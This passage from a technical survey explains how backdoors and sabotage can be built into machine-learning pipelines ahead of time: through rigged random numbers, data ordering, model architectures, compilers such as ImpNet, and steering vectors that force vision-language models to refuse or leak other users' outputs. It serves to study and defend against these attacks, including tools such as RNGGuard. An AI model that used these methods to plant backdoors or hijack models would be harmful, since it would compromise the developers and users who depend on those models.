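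### How far the access extends

These results depend on what a runtime lets its extensions do. ONNX Runtime's training software gives them the widest access, letting an extension read and change both weights and gradients after the gradients are computed and before the optimiser uses them. PyTorch doesn't give extensions such general access, so malicious code has to attach to particular parts of the model through documented features. In TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running finished models, an extension receives only the inputs the runtime passes to it and can't take part in training. It can still change a clean model's outputs, but only until the victim removes it.

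The most permissive of these is also becoming less common. Rohan138 reports on GitHub, in *onnxruntime-training package has been deprecated*, that Microsoft's ready-made training package stopped at version 1.19.2, the one AiSPY used, and that new users probably have to build the software themselves. piwheels' release list, *onnxruntime-training*, dates that version to September 2024. The main runtime is still being developed, and NewReleases' *ONNX Runtime v1.28.2* lists a release numbered 1.28.2. Few organisations are therefore likely to train models on exactly the software used in the experiment, though other runtimes also accept extensions.

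In every case, the victim must first install the extension, usually by downloading a malicious or hijacked package. The backdoor experiments cover only image classifiers, but Rahaman and colleagues expect the carrier to work for audio and other continuous data, where faint noise can hide in the same way. Text is harder because even a slight change to a word produces a different word or a spelling mistake.

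## Attacks through random numbers and starting weights

Training software asks for random numbers at many points. Someone who can predict or control them may be able to influence a model, or learn about its data, without poisoning the data or rewriting the loss function. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, surveyed where the numbers come from and what an attacker could do with them. The main uses during training are these:

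| Use | What the random numbers decide | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | the values from which training starts | lower accuracy or slow training down |
| Batch order | which examples the model sees together, and when | lower accuracy, slow training down or add a backdoor |
| Augmentation | how the software crops, flips or recolours each image | add a backdoor |
| Dropout | which neurons the software switches off at each step, so that the model doesn't rely on a few of them | make the model worse at chosen classes |
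| Privacy noise | the noise that hides each person's data | remove the noise and reconstruct private data |

### What a seed reveals

Physical sources of randomness, such as heat noise in a circuit, are too slow for most of this work, so the software uses a pseudorandom number generator. One common design computes each number from the one before:

X_{n+1} = (aX_n + c) mod m

If a generator multiplies the previous number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16, a seed of 7 always produces 6, 1, 8 and 11. Real generators use far larger numbers and scramble the output, but the same seed still gives the same sequence. Anyone who knows the seed and the software can work out the initial weights, the batch order and the dropout choices. Developers often want this because it lets them repeat a run exactly. Where security matters, the seed has to be secret and come from a range too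 large to search.

Prabhu and colleagues examined 13 frameworks and libraries and found no common practice for seeding random number generators. PyTorch and TensorFlow normally take their seeds from the operating system's pool of physical randomness. JAX makes users supply their own, which makes results easier to repeat but leaves security to people who may know little about it. Some others use seeds based on the system clock, a fixed default or a number between one and a billion. Most developers test only basic properties, such as whether the same seed gives the same output.

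Privacy noise needs a cryptographically secure generator, whose output no efficient algorithm can distinguish from true randomness. Only two of the six privacy and federated-learning libraries offered one, and in one of them, Opacus, it was optional and relied on an add-on not updated since 2021. A tool for auditing privacy guarantees reported about as many violations with the secure generator as without it, so it couldn't detect a weak generator.

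The survey identifies three targets: the source of the seed, a library that the framework depends on, and the framework itself. An attacker who controls the seed source can predict or choose the whole sequence of random numbers. A malicious library also lets the attacker replace the generator without changing the victim's training code. Controlling the framework gives the attacker the most power, because they can rewrite functions such as dropout directly, but these changes are easier to notice.

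Taking a random seed from a clock provides little protection. In federated learning, participants train a shared model by sending updates, instead of their data, to a server. The server adds noise to the combined update so that nobody can reconstruct a participant's data from it. One library took the seed for this noise from the server's clock and changed it predictably each round. If a malicious participant can narrow the server's starting time to a 10-second window, there are 10 million possible seeds at microsecond precision, or about 23 bits, which an ordinary computer can search. With the right seed, the participant can reproduce the noise and subtract it.

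Prabhu and colleagues present this as a calculation, not an experiment. It exploits an existing weakness, but an attacker could create the same weakness on purpose by slipping a predictable seed into a library that many organisations use.

### Attacks on the initial weights

Initial weights have to differ from one another. If two neurons in a layer start with identical connections, training computes the same gradient for both, and they stay identical.

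The weights also need the right scale. A common method called Kaiming initialisation draws each weight from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. In a plain network, this keeps signals at roughly the same size from layer to layer. A malicious function that halved every weight would also halve the signal at each layer, making it about a thousand times too small after ten layers. Many networks rescale signals between layers, which would weaken such a crude attack.

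An attacker needs to know something about the architecture, because the right scale for the starting weights depends on it, but nothing about the training data. The software sets these weights before it reads the first example, so the attacker can finish the code before the victim has collected any data. According to Prabhu and colleagues, known attacks of this kind reduce accuracy or lengthen training. Most attackers would find this less useful than a backdoor, though a victim could easily mistake the damage for poor training settings.

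### False certificates of robustness

A malicious generator can also corrupt a safety check on a finished model. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked randomised smoothing, which estimates how far someone could alter an input without changing the model's answer. The software adds random noise to the input thousands of times and counts the answers. It then certifies a radius within which the answer should stay the same:

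R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A and p_B are the shares of the most common and second most common answers, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.32. If rigged noise changes the shares to 99% and 1%, the radius rises to 0.58, although the model is no more robust.

The formula assumes normally distributed noise. Dahiya and colleagues altered the default generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, so that the noise was no longer normal. In some of the 64-bit numbers, one version changed only the bit that decides whether a noise value is positive or negative. At its strongest setting, all the noise was positive, so the software tested only some of the directions in which an input could change.

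The experiment used 500 images from CIFAR-10. At that setting, the certified radius was more than 1.5 times the correct one for 28% of the images that could be compared, and 81 times for the worst image. It was smaller than the correct one for 24%. At a milder setting, the radius was more than 1.5 times the correct one for 9% of the images. Earlier work on ImageNet suggests why an overstated radius matters. The chance of finding an adversarial example was 17% when the search extended to 1.5 times the correct radius, and 53% when it extended to twice the correct radius.

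The attacks passed the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's standard randomness tests at the default settings. Those tests are designed to detect patterns in a stream of bits, while smoothing needs noise with a particular distribution. The strongest attack would still be easy to catch because its noise is always positive, so the average is well above zero.

Dahiya and colleagues cite a precedent for an attacker who controls only the generator, a scenario they admit may seem unrealistic. The US National Security Agency promoted the generator Dual_EC_DRBG for an official standard, and the security company RSA made it the default in a cryptography library. Researchers suspected a backdoor early on, and documents leaked in 2013 confirmed that the agency had a programme to weaken encryption.

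### A backdoor in the random choices

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that rigged random numbers can be enough to create a backdoor that nobody can efficiently detect. Their attacker is a company that trains models for clients. It uses the client's data and follows the prescribed training algorithm exactly, but rigs the random numbers the algorithm uses.

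The proof covers random Fourier features, a method that computes many random features of an input and learns only how to combine them:

h(x) = sign( Σ w_i cos(2π(⟨g_i, x⟩ + b_i)) )

The vectors g_i and offsets b_i are random and fixed, and training determines only the weights w_i. An honest trainer draws each g_i from a standard normal distribution. The attacker picks a secret vector k, the backdoor key, and draws each g_i so that its inner product with k is very close to a half-integer, such as 2.5 or −0.5.

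To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds k to an input, which adds a half-integer to the bracket inside every cosine. A cosine of 2π times a number repeats when the number grows by 1 and changes sign when it grows by ½. For example, if the bracket was 0.1, the feature was 0.81. Adding 3.5 makes the bracket 3.6 and the feature −0.81. Every feature changes sign, so the sum does too, and the model gives the opposite answer.

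*Backdoors in ML Models* (Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu, 2026) describes a variant in which the inner products are close to whole numbers. Adding k then leaves every feature unchanged, so two very different inputs get the same answer.

The rigged vectors look normal in almost every direction. Along k, however, they fall into thin, evenly spaced bands, and cryptographers call the result a "Gaussian pancake" distribution. Finding the bands without knowing k is a form of the Continuous Learning With Errors problem. In its basic version, someone receives pairs (y, z), in which y is a normally distributed vector, and has to decide whether z is simply random or follows

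z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is a secret direction, γ a scale and e a little noise. Other researchers had shown that an efficient solution would also solve lattice problems on which much of post-quantum cryptography relies. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that any efficient test for the backdoor would solve this problem, even if the tester had all the weights and training data. The guarantee is therefore conditional, since nobody has proved that the lattice problems are hard.

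A proof that the model was trained honestly wouldn't protect the client unless it also covered the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply these numbers, or that several servers generate them jointly so that only one of them needs to be honest.

The construction doesn't depend on the client's data, so an attacker could write the sampling code in advance and perhaps distribute it in a library. But the guarantee covers only the finished model, so an auditor who read the library's code might find the rigged sampler. The key is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other and use the difference on any other input.

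### A working version and a doubt about its value

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the attack with ordinary scientific Python software. Their main test used inputs of 64 numbers, 1,200 random features and a key that changed ten of the 64 numbers. The backdoored model was 68.8% accurate on unmodified inputs, compared with 68.4% for a clean model. The key changed 86.9% of answers at first, and at least 99.8% after they made the inner products cluster more tightly around half-integers.

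Collins and colleagues ran six statistical tests, and none distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one. This is limited evidence that the backdoor is hard to detect, because no test was designed to search for bands along an unknown direction. They also compared two clean models to check that the tests could detect a real difference. The tests found none, which by their own reasoning suggests that the tests had little power. They acknowledge that the cryptographic problem may not be hard at such small sizes. The experiment mainly shows that the attack is easy to program.

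A random false key changed 49% of answers, so someone without the real key could probably change the answer for most inputs by trying a few random keys. This helps to explain an objection to the original construction. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) argues more generally that an efficient attacker without the key can do better than the key's owner. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoor needs much smaller changes than natural adversarial examples do. If Bogdanov and colleagues are right, the backdoor is hard to detect but adds little to what an attacker could do anyway.

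### Why the proof does not cover ordinary deep networks

In random Fourier features, the random vectors stay in the finished model as the software drew them. An ordinary neural network also starts with random weights, but training changes them over many steps, which may destroy a pattern hidden in them. For this reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept. They leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training, and Collins and colleagues didn't test this.

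Depth adds another difficulty. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the construction has a single layer of weights from a known random distribution, so the attacker doesn't have to control how a signal changes as it passes through later layers. Goldwasser and colleagues also have a version for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. It relies on a different assumption, that sparse principal component analysis (finding a faint pattern that affects only a few of many variables) is hard.

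Bogdanov and colleagues extended the idea to some deep networks. The first layer must be a random matrix A that compresses the input and never changes during training. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The attacker picks a vector z of +1s and −1s and then draws A so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to an input therefore barely changes the first layer's output or the outputs of later layers.

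When the compression is strong, the rigged matrix is so close to an honest one that even someone with unlimited computing power could rarely tell them apart. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient attacker without the key z can find inputs that collide as closely as those the key's owner can find. The owner can make two different inputs look almost the same to the model but, unlike a BadNets attacker, can't choose the label. The proof doesn't cover most deep networks, because their first layer is trained.

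Other extensions are less practical or can't be fully prepared in advance. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* describes a method for arbitrary networks that disguises programs with advanced cryptography, but it is still too inefficient to use. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) concerns backdoors in already-trained image classifiers, so the attacker can't finish the work before the model exists.

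### Changing the order of the data

Training normally takes examples in random order, and the order affects the result. After one pass through N batches with learning rate η, the weights are approximately

θ₁ − η Σ_j ∇L_j + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} ∇²L_j ∇L_k

where L_j is the loss on batch j. The first sum is the same in any order. The second includes only pairs in which batch k came before batch j, so it changes with the order.

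*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) attacks models through the order of their training data, without altering any examples. The attack code could sit in the sampling software, the operating system or even a disk. To add a backdoor, it searches for clean examples whose combined gradient resembles that of a poisoned batch, and trains the model on them. This resembles the gradient matching in Witches' Brew, but the code selects examples instead of editing them.

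An attacker can write this code in advance but can't choose the order of the training data in advance, because a harmful order depends on the data and on the current state of the model. In the black-box form, the attacker can't see the victim's model, so the code trains a surrogate model alongside the victim's on the same batches and only collects data during the first epoch. The attack is therefore adaptive, and it adds computation because the victim's machines have to train a second model. The surrogate can be much simpler than the victim's model, which limits the added computation.

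On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 91% (±13 points) of triggered inputs when the attacker could see the model. The black-box version worked on 68% (±19 points), compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned images. Sabotaging the model's accuracy was easier than planting a backdoor. When the code sorted individual images into batches by how badly the surrogate model did on them, image classifiers' accuracy fell to roughly that of random guessing. Reordering whole batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11 to 12 points but hardly affected a news article classifier.

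### DiffusionHijack

Random numbers also matter after training. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits the prompt. With the usual deterministic method, the noise and the prompt determine the picture. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the function that supplies the noise with one that always returns noise chosen by the attacker. The model's weights don't change, so checking the model file doesn't reveal the attack.

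You and colleagues report perfect similarity (1.00) in 100 trials on each of three models. But these trials compare repeated runs with the same prompt, and fixed noise should give the same picture every time. The attacker has to know the prompt in advance to get a particular picture. Without that knowledge, similarity was only 0.22 to 0.28. For comparison, two normal pictures made from the same prompt with different noise scored about 0.18 on one of these models in the main experiment.

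They also report that 98% to 100% of the attack's unsafe pictures got past a safety filter. In the same test, they give cosine distances of 2.2 to 2.6 between prompt and picture, but a cosine distance can't exceed 2, so those results need checking. Their claim that the attack is "inherently undetectable" is too strong, because a user who ran one prompt twice would notice the identical pictures, and a check of the installed software could find the altered function.

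The attack works, but it is narrower than its description suggests. Before a model exists, an attacker can write code that will fix the noise, but finding noise that produces a chosen picture requires the finished model. You et al. propose a quantum random number generator as a defence. The defence works in their tests because the noise bypasses the compromised function, and they acknowledge that the operating system's randomness would also stop fixed noise at far lower cost.

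### RNGGuard

Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard to protect existing software without waiting for its developers to fix it. The tool first searches a framework's source code for functions that use random numbers, directly or through other functions. When a program starts, RNGGuard replaces the basic random functions in memory. The researchers tested it mainly on PyTorch.

In static mode, it enforces rules about where random numbers come from. It gives a generator a secure seed if the program hasn't specified one, and uses a cryptographically secure generator for privacy noise. In dynamic mode, it also tests whether samples of 100 numbers follow the expected distribution. It warns when untampered numbers would fit that poorly less than 1% of the time. A long training run involves many tests, so some false alarms seem unavoidable.

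They measured the cost by training a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 for one epoch. Without privacy noise, training took 15 seconds normally, 22 in static mode (47% more) and 132 in dynamic mode. With privacy noise, static mode added 16.5%. The paper gives about 650% for dynamic mode, but its more detailed timings imply over 900%:

| Training with privacy noise | Time for one epoch |
|---|---|
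| Without RNGGuard | 55 s |
| Dynamic mode, training waits for each test | 571 s |
| Tests run alongside training | 374 s |
| Tests run alongside training, on every tenth sequence | 108 s |

Even the fastest version of dynamic mode nearly doubles the training time, so static mode looks more practical for routine use.

RNGGuard caught a test attack that replaced normally distributed initial weights with uniformly distributed ones. After the repair, the model reached 21.4% accuracy, compared with 21.1% for an unattacked model. Both figures are so low for a ten-class task that their similarity is weak evidence that RNGGuard preserves a good model's performance.

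RNGGuard's statistical tests would probably miss the backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed, because the tests look at numbers one at a time and the pattern appears only along a secret direction. RNGGuard's static mode could prevent that backdoor by replacing the rigged generator, if the attacker's code draws its numbers through a function that RNGGuard controls. Static mode would not stop a compromised disk from changing the order of the data.

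## Backdoors in model architectures and compilers

Developers choose a model's architecture before training, and training changes only the weights. A backdoor made only of connections and fixed arithmetic is therefore complete before training begins, and retraining the model from new random weights on new data doesn't remove it. Developers often copy architecture code from public projects, even when they discard the weights that come with it.

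### A second path through the network

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed how to build a backdoor into a network's architecture. In an ordinary image classifier, convolutional layers pick out shapes and textures, a pooling layer shrinks the result to a fixed size, and the final layers choose a class. The researchers added a direct connection from the original picture to the pooling layer, with a trigger detector on it. The detector outputs roughly zero and the network works as usual unless the trigger is present, in which case the detector adds very large numbers that outweigh the convolutional layers' output.

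The detector has to read the original picture because the attacker doesn't know the convolutional weights and so can't predict what the trigger will look like after those layers. It also can't rely on trained weights of its own, so it uses fixed arithmetic that exaggerates extreme pixel values. In the first version, a pixel with brightness x, from −1 for black to 1 for white, got the score (eˣ − 1)¹⁰. A white pixel scored about 224, and a light grey one (x = 0.5) about 0.013.

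That version detected a small block of white pixels, so an ordinary white patch in a photograph could trigger it. The improved version multiplies a score for white pixels by a score for black pixels in the same 3×3 area. The product is large only where both occur, as in a tiny checkerboard.

False alarms during training can destroy the backdoor. If the detector fires often, the network can learn to cancel its output, for example by learning the same function and subtracting it. Bober-Irizar and colleagues also tried to find backdoored designs with an automatic architecture search. The effects were too small to change many predictions, and fine-tuning removed them within a few epochs.

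### Retraining from scratch

The main test compared three attacks on the VGG-11 architecture: BadNets, a "handcrafted" attack that edits a trained model's weights directly, and the architectural backdoor. The researchers trained the models on CIFAR-10 and checked that each backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. Then, acting as an honest user, they kept the architectures, replaced all the weights with random ones and trained on photographs of 12 celebrities from the IMDB-Wiki dataset. They repeated this training 50 times.

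After retraining, the trigger affected the BadNets and handcrafted models no more than it affected a clean model. The architectural backdoor still reduced accuracy to random guessing, a drop the paper gives as eightfold in one place and tenfold in another. In one example, the model labelled every triggered face as Will Smith.

The first two backdoors were bound to disappear because the user had discarded the weights that contained them. The third result is more informative because the backdoor worked with weights and data that didn't exist when the attacker wrote the architecture. This backdoor also survived fine-tuning from German to Belgian traffic signs, which removed the handcrafted backdoor after one epoch and the BadNets backdoor more slowly.

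The architectural backdoor slightly lowered clean accuracy. The table shows the CIFAR-10 results when the user uses the attacker's trained model unchanged.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| BadNets | 81.2% | 10.1% |
| Handcrafted | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

These are the best of 50 models for each attack. Someone who publishes only an architecture can't make this selection.

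A more serious limitation is that the attacker can't choose which wrong answer the model gives. The detector's large outputs still pass through the final layers, and the weights of those layers, which the attacker doesn't know, determine the predicted class. To choose the class in advance, the attacker would need an architecture that treats the output classes differently.

### Control over the answer

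Later researchers made architectural backdoors more flexible. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoors hidden in common components such as activation functions and pooling layers. These backdoors also persist after full retraining. Both this paper and the earlier work dealt with image classifiers.

Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, extended the idea to models that combine images and text. Their backdoor changes the model's internal representation φ(x) at one layer:

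φ̃(x) = φ(x) + s·T(x)

T(x) is 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and s is a steering vector that pushes the model towards some behaviour. The vector for refusal is the scaled difference between the model's average representation of 32 prompts it refused and its average representation of 32 harmless prompts.

With the trigger present, Qwen3-VL refused every harmless question in the test, and LLaVA-1.5 refused at least 98.7%. A second vector made both models label harmful images as harmless in every test case. A third made them identify other makes of car as BMWs nearly every time. Accuracy without the trigger did not change.

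Steering can also degrade the triggered answers, which the attacker may not want. In an image search model, one vector raised the share of women among the top results from 15% to 65%, but the share of searches that ranked the right picture first fell from 35% to 12%.

The attacker can write the trigger detector in advance, but the steering vector comes from the trained model, so these backdoors are model-dependent rather than precomputed. Another model would represent refusal differently, and retraining from scratch would make the old vector useless.

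Briglia and colleagues also tested whether people could find the altered code. They gave 14 machine-learning practitioners a clean and a backdoored file for each of two models, and 15 minutes to say which versions they preferred. Eight preferred the backdoored file for one model and ten for the other, and nobody raised a security concern. The researchers then warned them about a possible backdoor and gave them five more minutes. One person found it, in only one of the models. The group was small and had little time, but participants had only four files to read, whereas a real reviewer would first have to find the suspicious file.

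### Leaks between users in one batch

Model servers usually process several users' requests together, because this makes better use of the hardware. The requests share a batch but shouldn't affect one another. Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation*, changed the structure of language models so that a trigger in the attacker's request breaks this separation. They describe three attacks:

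- "Get" copies another user's output to the attacker.
- "Set" replaces another user's output with the attacker's.
- "Steer" pushes another user's output in a chosen direction, such as a refusal.

The get and set attacks copy memory from one position in the batch to another. The researchers ran no experiments on them, reasoning that the attacks must succeed whenever the trigger activates them. Neither attack can read the victim's prompt directly, because the model processes the prompt before the copying starts.

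Steering can get around this by making the model repeat the prompt in its answer. In tests on three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, the method worked 88% to 100% of the time when the attacker altered the best layer. The rate fell as low as 7% with a poorly chosen layer, but an attacker could test every layer beforehand and use the best one. The attacker can't choose which users share a batch, so the attack suits indiscriminate eavesdropping better than spying on a particular person.

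As built, this attack also needs the trained model. The detector compares a value inside the first layer with a constant, which the attacker finds by running the trigger phrase through the trained model. The steering vectors come from training that model further. But copying memory doesn't depend on any learned values, so some attacks of this kind might be prepared before the weights exist.

### How ImpNet changes a model

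A malicious compiler can add a backdoor to a model after training, even if the attacker finished writing the compiler long before. The attacker can also choose the model's output without knowing the weights. Clifford and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with an attack called ImpNet.

A machine-learning compiler first represents the model as a graph of operations and then translates this graph, in several stages, into machine code. Clifford and colleagues modified TVM, a widely used compiler. At the graph stage, their version adds a detector that examines the model's input and produces a value d, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. It then adds a conditional output, which works like this:

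output = (1 − d)·y + d·y*

Here y is the model's real answer and y* is the attacker's. The output is y when d is 0, so clean inputs are unaffected, and y* when d is 1. The compiler then translates the enlarged graph as usual.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues' backdoor interferes with the middle of the network, so its effect on the output depends on the trained layers that follow. ImpNet replaces the output, so the attacker doesn't need to know what any layer has learned.

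The attacker still has to know something about the model's inputs and outputs. The same output position might mean "harmless" in one classifier and "spam" in another. A compiler used by many unknown victims would therefore need some way to recognise the kind of model it was compiling, but Clifford and colleagues don't describe one. Their experiment shows that a compiler can insert the backdoor, but not how well one version would work on many different models.

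### A trigger made of repetition

ImpNet's trigger is a pattern of repetition. The attacker builds a sequence of ones and zeros, s, into the compiler. The trigger is present if some value A appears in the input at every position marked 1 and at none of the positions marked 0. In symbols, there must be a value A and a starting offset Δ such that, for every i from 1 to the length of s,

x_{i+Δ} = A if s_i = 1, and x_{i+Δ} ≠ A if s_i = 0.

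Suppose the sequence is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1. The words "and we sang and danced and" match it, with "and" as the repeated value. So does "her two sons, her daughter, her", with "her" as the value, if we ignore the commas. The phrase "and we sang, danced and" doesn't match, because its fourth word should be "and". The attacker can fix the pattern years ahead and later choose words to suit the text they want to get past the model. In the paper's demonstration, a passage threatening violence passed a harmful-content classifier because its "and"s had the right spacing.

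Clifford and colleagues measure in bits how hard a trigger is to guess, with each extra bit doubling the number of possibilities. Their text example has seven spacings with nine possible lengths each, giving 9⁷ (about 4.8 million) patterns, or just over 22 bits. They searched Wikipedia for the pattern and found no match, so ordinary test data is very unlikely to activate the backdoor.

For images, the trigger occupies a 10×10 patch with three colour channels, or 300 values. Each value either equals the chosen colour level or differs from it by a single step, a difference too small for people to see. This gives 300 bits, or about 10⁹⁰ possible patterns.

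Clifford and colleagues call the backdoor undetectable to anyone who can only feed inputs to the model and look at the outputs. This claim is convincing for the image trigger but less so for the text trigger, because a determined defender who knew the trigger's style could test 4.8 million patterns on a fast model. The paper claims only that 22 bits would stop a casual defender.

The attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy did not fall, because the detector checks an exact rule and doesn't have to learn anything. The exact rule also makes the attack fragile, since JPEG compression or a little random noise could destroy the image trigger before it reaches the model. Clifford and colleagues expect that an attacker could design a sturdier trigger, but they didn't build one.

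### How ImpNet could reach a victim

Clifford and colleagues describe three ways in which a victim might receive the backdoor:

- The victim downloads a model that the attacker has already compiled. In this case the victim never handles the malicious compiler, and the attacker needs a finished model to compile.
- The victim installs a ready-made compiler program, finds one preinstalled on a device, or sends the model to an outside compilation service.
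- The attacker contributes code to a legitimate compiler, such as support for a new chip or a new way to speed models up, and the compiler's maintainers accept it.

The second and third routes fit a precomputed attack best, because the same compiler can add the backdoor to models trained later. In the third, the attacker must get the code past the maintainers. Clifford and colleagues think that only a line-by-line review would find the backdoor, because the code contains no ordinary programming error for an automatic tool to catch.

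Checking the training data or the weights can't reveal ImpNet, because the data contains no poison and the compiler leaves the weights unchanged. Retraining from scratch doesn't help if the victim compiles the new model with the same compiler.

As with Thompson's C compiler, a program compiled from clean source code can still contain a backdoor, though the backdoor leaves traces in the compiled program. When Clifford and colleagues decompiled an infected BERT language model, they found about 600 extra lines in a 12,000-line function, within a program of tens of thousands of lines. They consider detection possible for someone who knows exactly what to look for, but impractical in general.

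### When an honest compiler activates the backdoor

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, put the backdoor in the model rather than the compiler. The trigger has no effect until the victim compiles the model with an unmodified, official compiler.

The attack exploits rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) gives 1, but (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the first sum has too many digits to keep the 1. Compilers rearrange calculations to make models faster, which slightly changes their outputs. In the researchers' tests on three normal models, the differences were around a millionth or less and never changed the predicted class.

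Chen and colleagues amplified these differences in four steps:

1. They split a trained model in two at its first activation layer, which passes a signal on only if it is large enough.
2. They optimised a trigger that produces unusually large signals in the first part.
3. They compiled the first part and looked for a threshold that triggered inputs usually cross in the compiled version but not in the original.
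4. They retrained the second part to give the attacker's answer when a signal crosses the threshold, and correct answers otherwise.

The experiments covered six image models, three compilers and two kinds of hardware. Before compilation, the trigger worked no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual. After compilation, the attack success rate was between 96.6% and 100%. The paper's summary gives 100%, which is true of most combinations. Accuracy on clean inputs was almost the same before and after compilation.

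The attack is model-dependent because the threshold depends on how the compiler rounds that model's calculations, so the attacker needs the finished model and a copy of a suitable compiler. A backdoor prepared for one compiler sometimes worked with others. It could also be deliberately restricted to one combination of compiler and hardware, where it worked 99.8% of the time, compared with about chance level on five others.

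Fine-tuning reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 24% and 18% in two ten-class models, where chance is about 10%, and from almost 100% to 5% in a hundred-class model. ImpNet would survive the same fine-tuning because the compiler adds it afterwards.

Chen and colleagues also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. For 31 of them, they found "natural triggers", patterns that nobody had planted but that usually changed the predicted class once the model was compiled. They searched for inputs on which a model's two highest scores were almost equal, so that a tiny rounding difference could swap their order. This is evidence that compilation can change a model's decisions, but natural triggers give an attacker much less control than a planted backdoor, and the patterns were rather large.

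### Suspicious graphs on public hubs

Protect AI's scanner found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, but the company's announcement, *4M Models Scanned* (2025), gives no separate number for architectural backdoors. The total also includes other problems, such as files that could run malicious code when opened. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, cites these figures in its introduction and connects them with architectural backdoors. In the announcement, Protect AI says it identified "additional architectural backdoors", but its explanation is about extending the scanner to more file formats and describes no attack.

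*PAIT ONNX 200*, Palo Alto Networks' explanation of the scanner's warning, describes an architectural backdoor as typically a parallel path from a model's input to its output. Bober-Irizar and colleagues' attack has such a path, but harmless models can have similar ones. Childress and colleagues point out that skip connections, which let a signal bypass some layers, are a common design feature.

The individual listings add little detail. Palo Alto Networks' *nvidia / GEAR-SONIC* marks a repository under Nvidia's name as "Suspicious" after a scan in July 2026. Palo Alto Networks' *dyingc / ppo-SnowballTarget* gives the same label to what appears to be a small game-playing model, scanned in October 2024. Neither listing identifies a trigger or shows that the model misbehaves, and false alarms seem at least as likely as attacks. Later in their survey, Childress and colleagues also treat the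 flagged models as suspicious rather than as confirmed exploits, because no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger them. They also mention ShadowLogic, a graph backdoor that the security company HiddenLayer built as a research demonstration.

Küchler and colleagues wrote a program that follows each user's data through a model's graph and checks whether it can affect another user's output. They ran it on 1,680 public model files from Hugging Face. They found such leaks, apparently accidental, in 269 files and proved 361 free of them for the input sizes they tested. The results for the other 1,050 were inconclusive, perhaps because the program can't yet analyse every kind of graph.

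All the leaks came from a standard operation that compresses numbers to save memory. It sets a common scale from the smallest and largest values in the whole batch, so one user's data can slightly change how another's is rounded. Küchler and colleagues think this would be hard to exploit.

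## What access the attacker still needs during training and deployment

An attacker who finishes the reusable part of an attack early still has to place and activate it. The table compares what six kinds of attack require.

| Attack | What the attacker must know beforehand | What the attacker must place | Does attacker code run during training? | What must happen at deployment | Does the attacker learn that it worked? |
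|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web poison | What kind of page developers collect, but not the model | Enough documents to survive crawling and filtering | No | Someone submits the trigger, unless the aim is a changed belief | Only by querying the model |
| Altered loss code | The task, likely architectures and general kind of data | Code in a training library | Yes | An input contains the trigger | Only by querying the model |
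| Runtime extension with marked samples | How the runtime works, and a shared secret | The extension and a marked sample, both at the same victim | Yes | Someone submits the visual trigger | Only by querying the model |
| Malicious random number generator | Which software supplies the numbers, and sometimes part of the architecture | A rigged seed source, library or framework | Usually | Nothing for sabotage; a secret key in the input for a backdoor | Rarely, though someone who strips out privacy noise sees the result |
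| Architectural backdoor | The input format, but not the weights or data | A model definition that the victim copies | Yes, as part of the model | Someone submits the trigger | Only by querying the model |
| Malicious compiler | The input format and the meaning of each output | The compiler, or its support for one kind of chip | No, it runs after training | Someone submits the trigger | Only by querying the model |

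The runtime extension is the hardest to place because the same victim must both install it and collect a marked image. If, for example, 1% of the organisations that train image models install the extension and 10% collect a marked image, and the two events are unrelated, the attack can work on only about one organisation in a thousand.

In attacks on random numbers, an attacker who controls only the seed can lower a model's accuracy, weaken its privacy or make it unfair to some groups, according to Prabhu and colleagues. The attacker must control a library or the framework itself to add backdoors or falsify robustness checks.

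### Who or what supplies the trigger

If the trigger is a pixel pattern or an odd phrase, somebody has to put it into the model's input. That is easy with a public chatbot and much harder with a model that analyzes scans inside a hospital. An AI agent, which browses the web or runs commands for its user, is easier to reach indirectly, because the attacker can leave the phrase on a page or in a file the agent will read.

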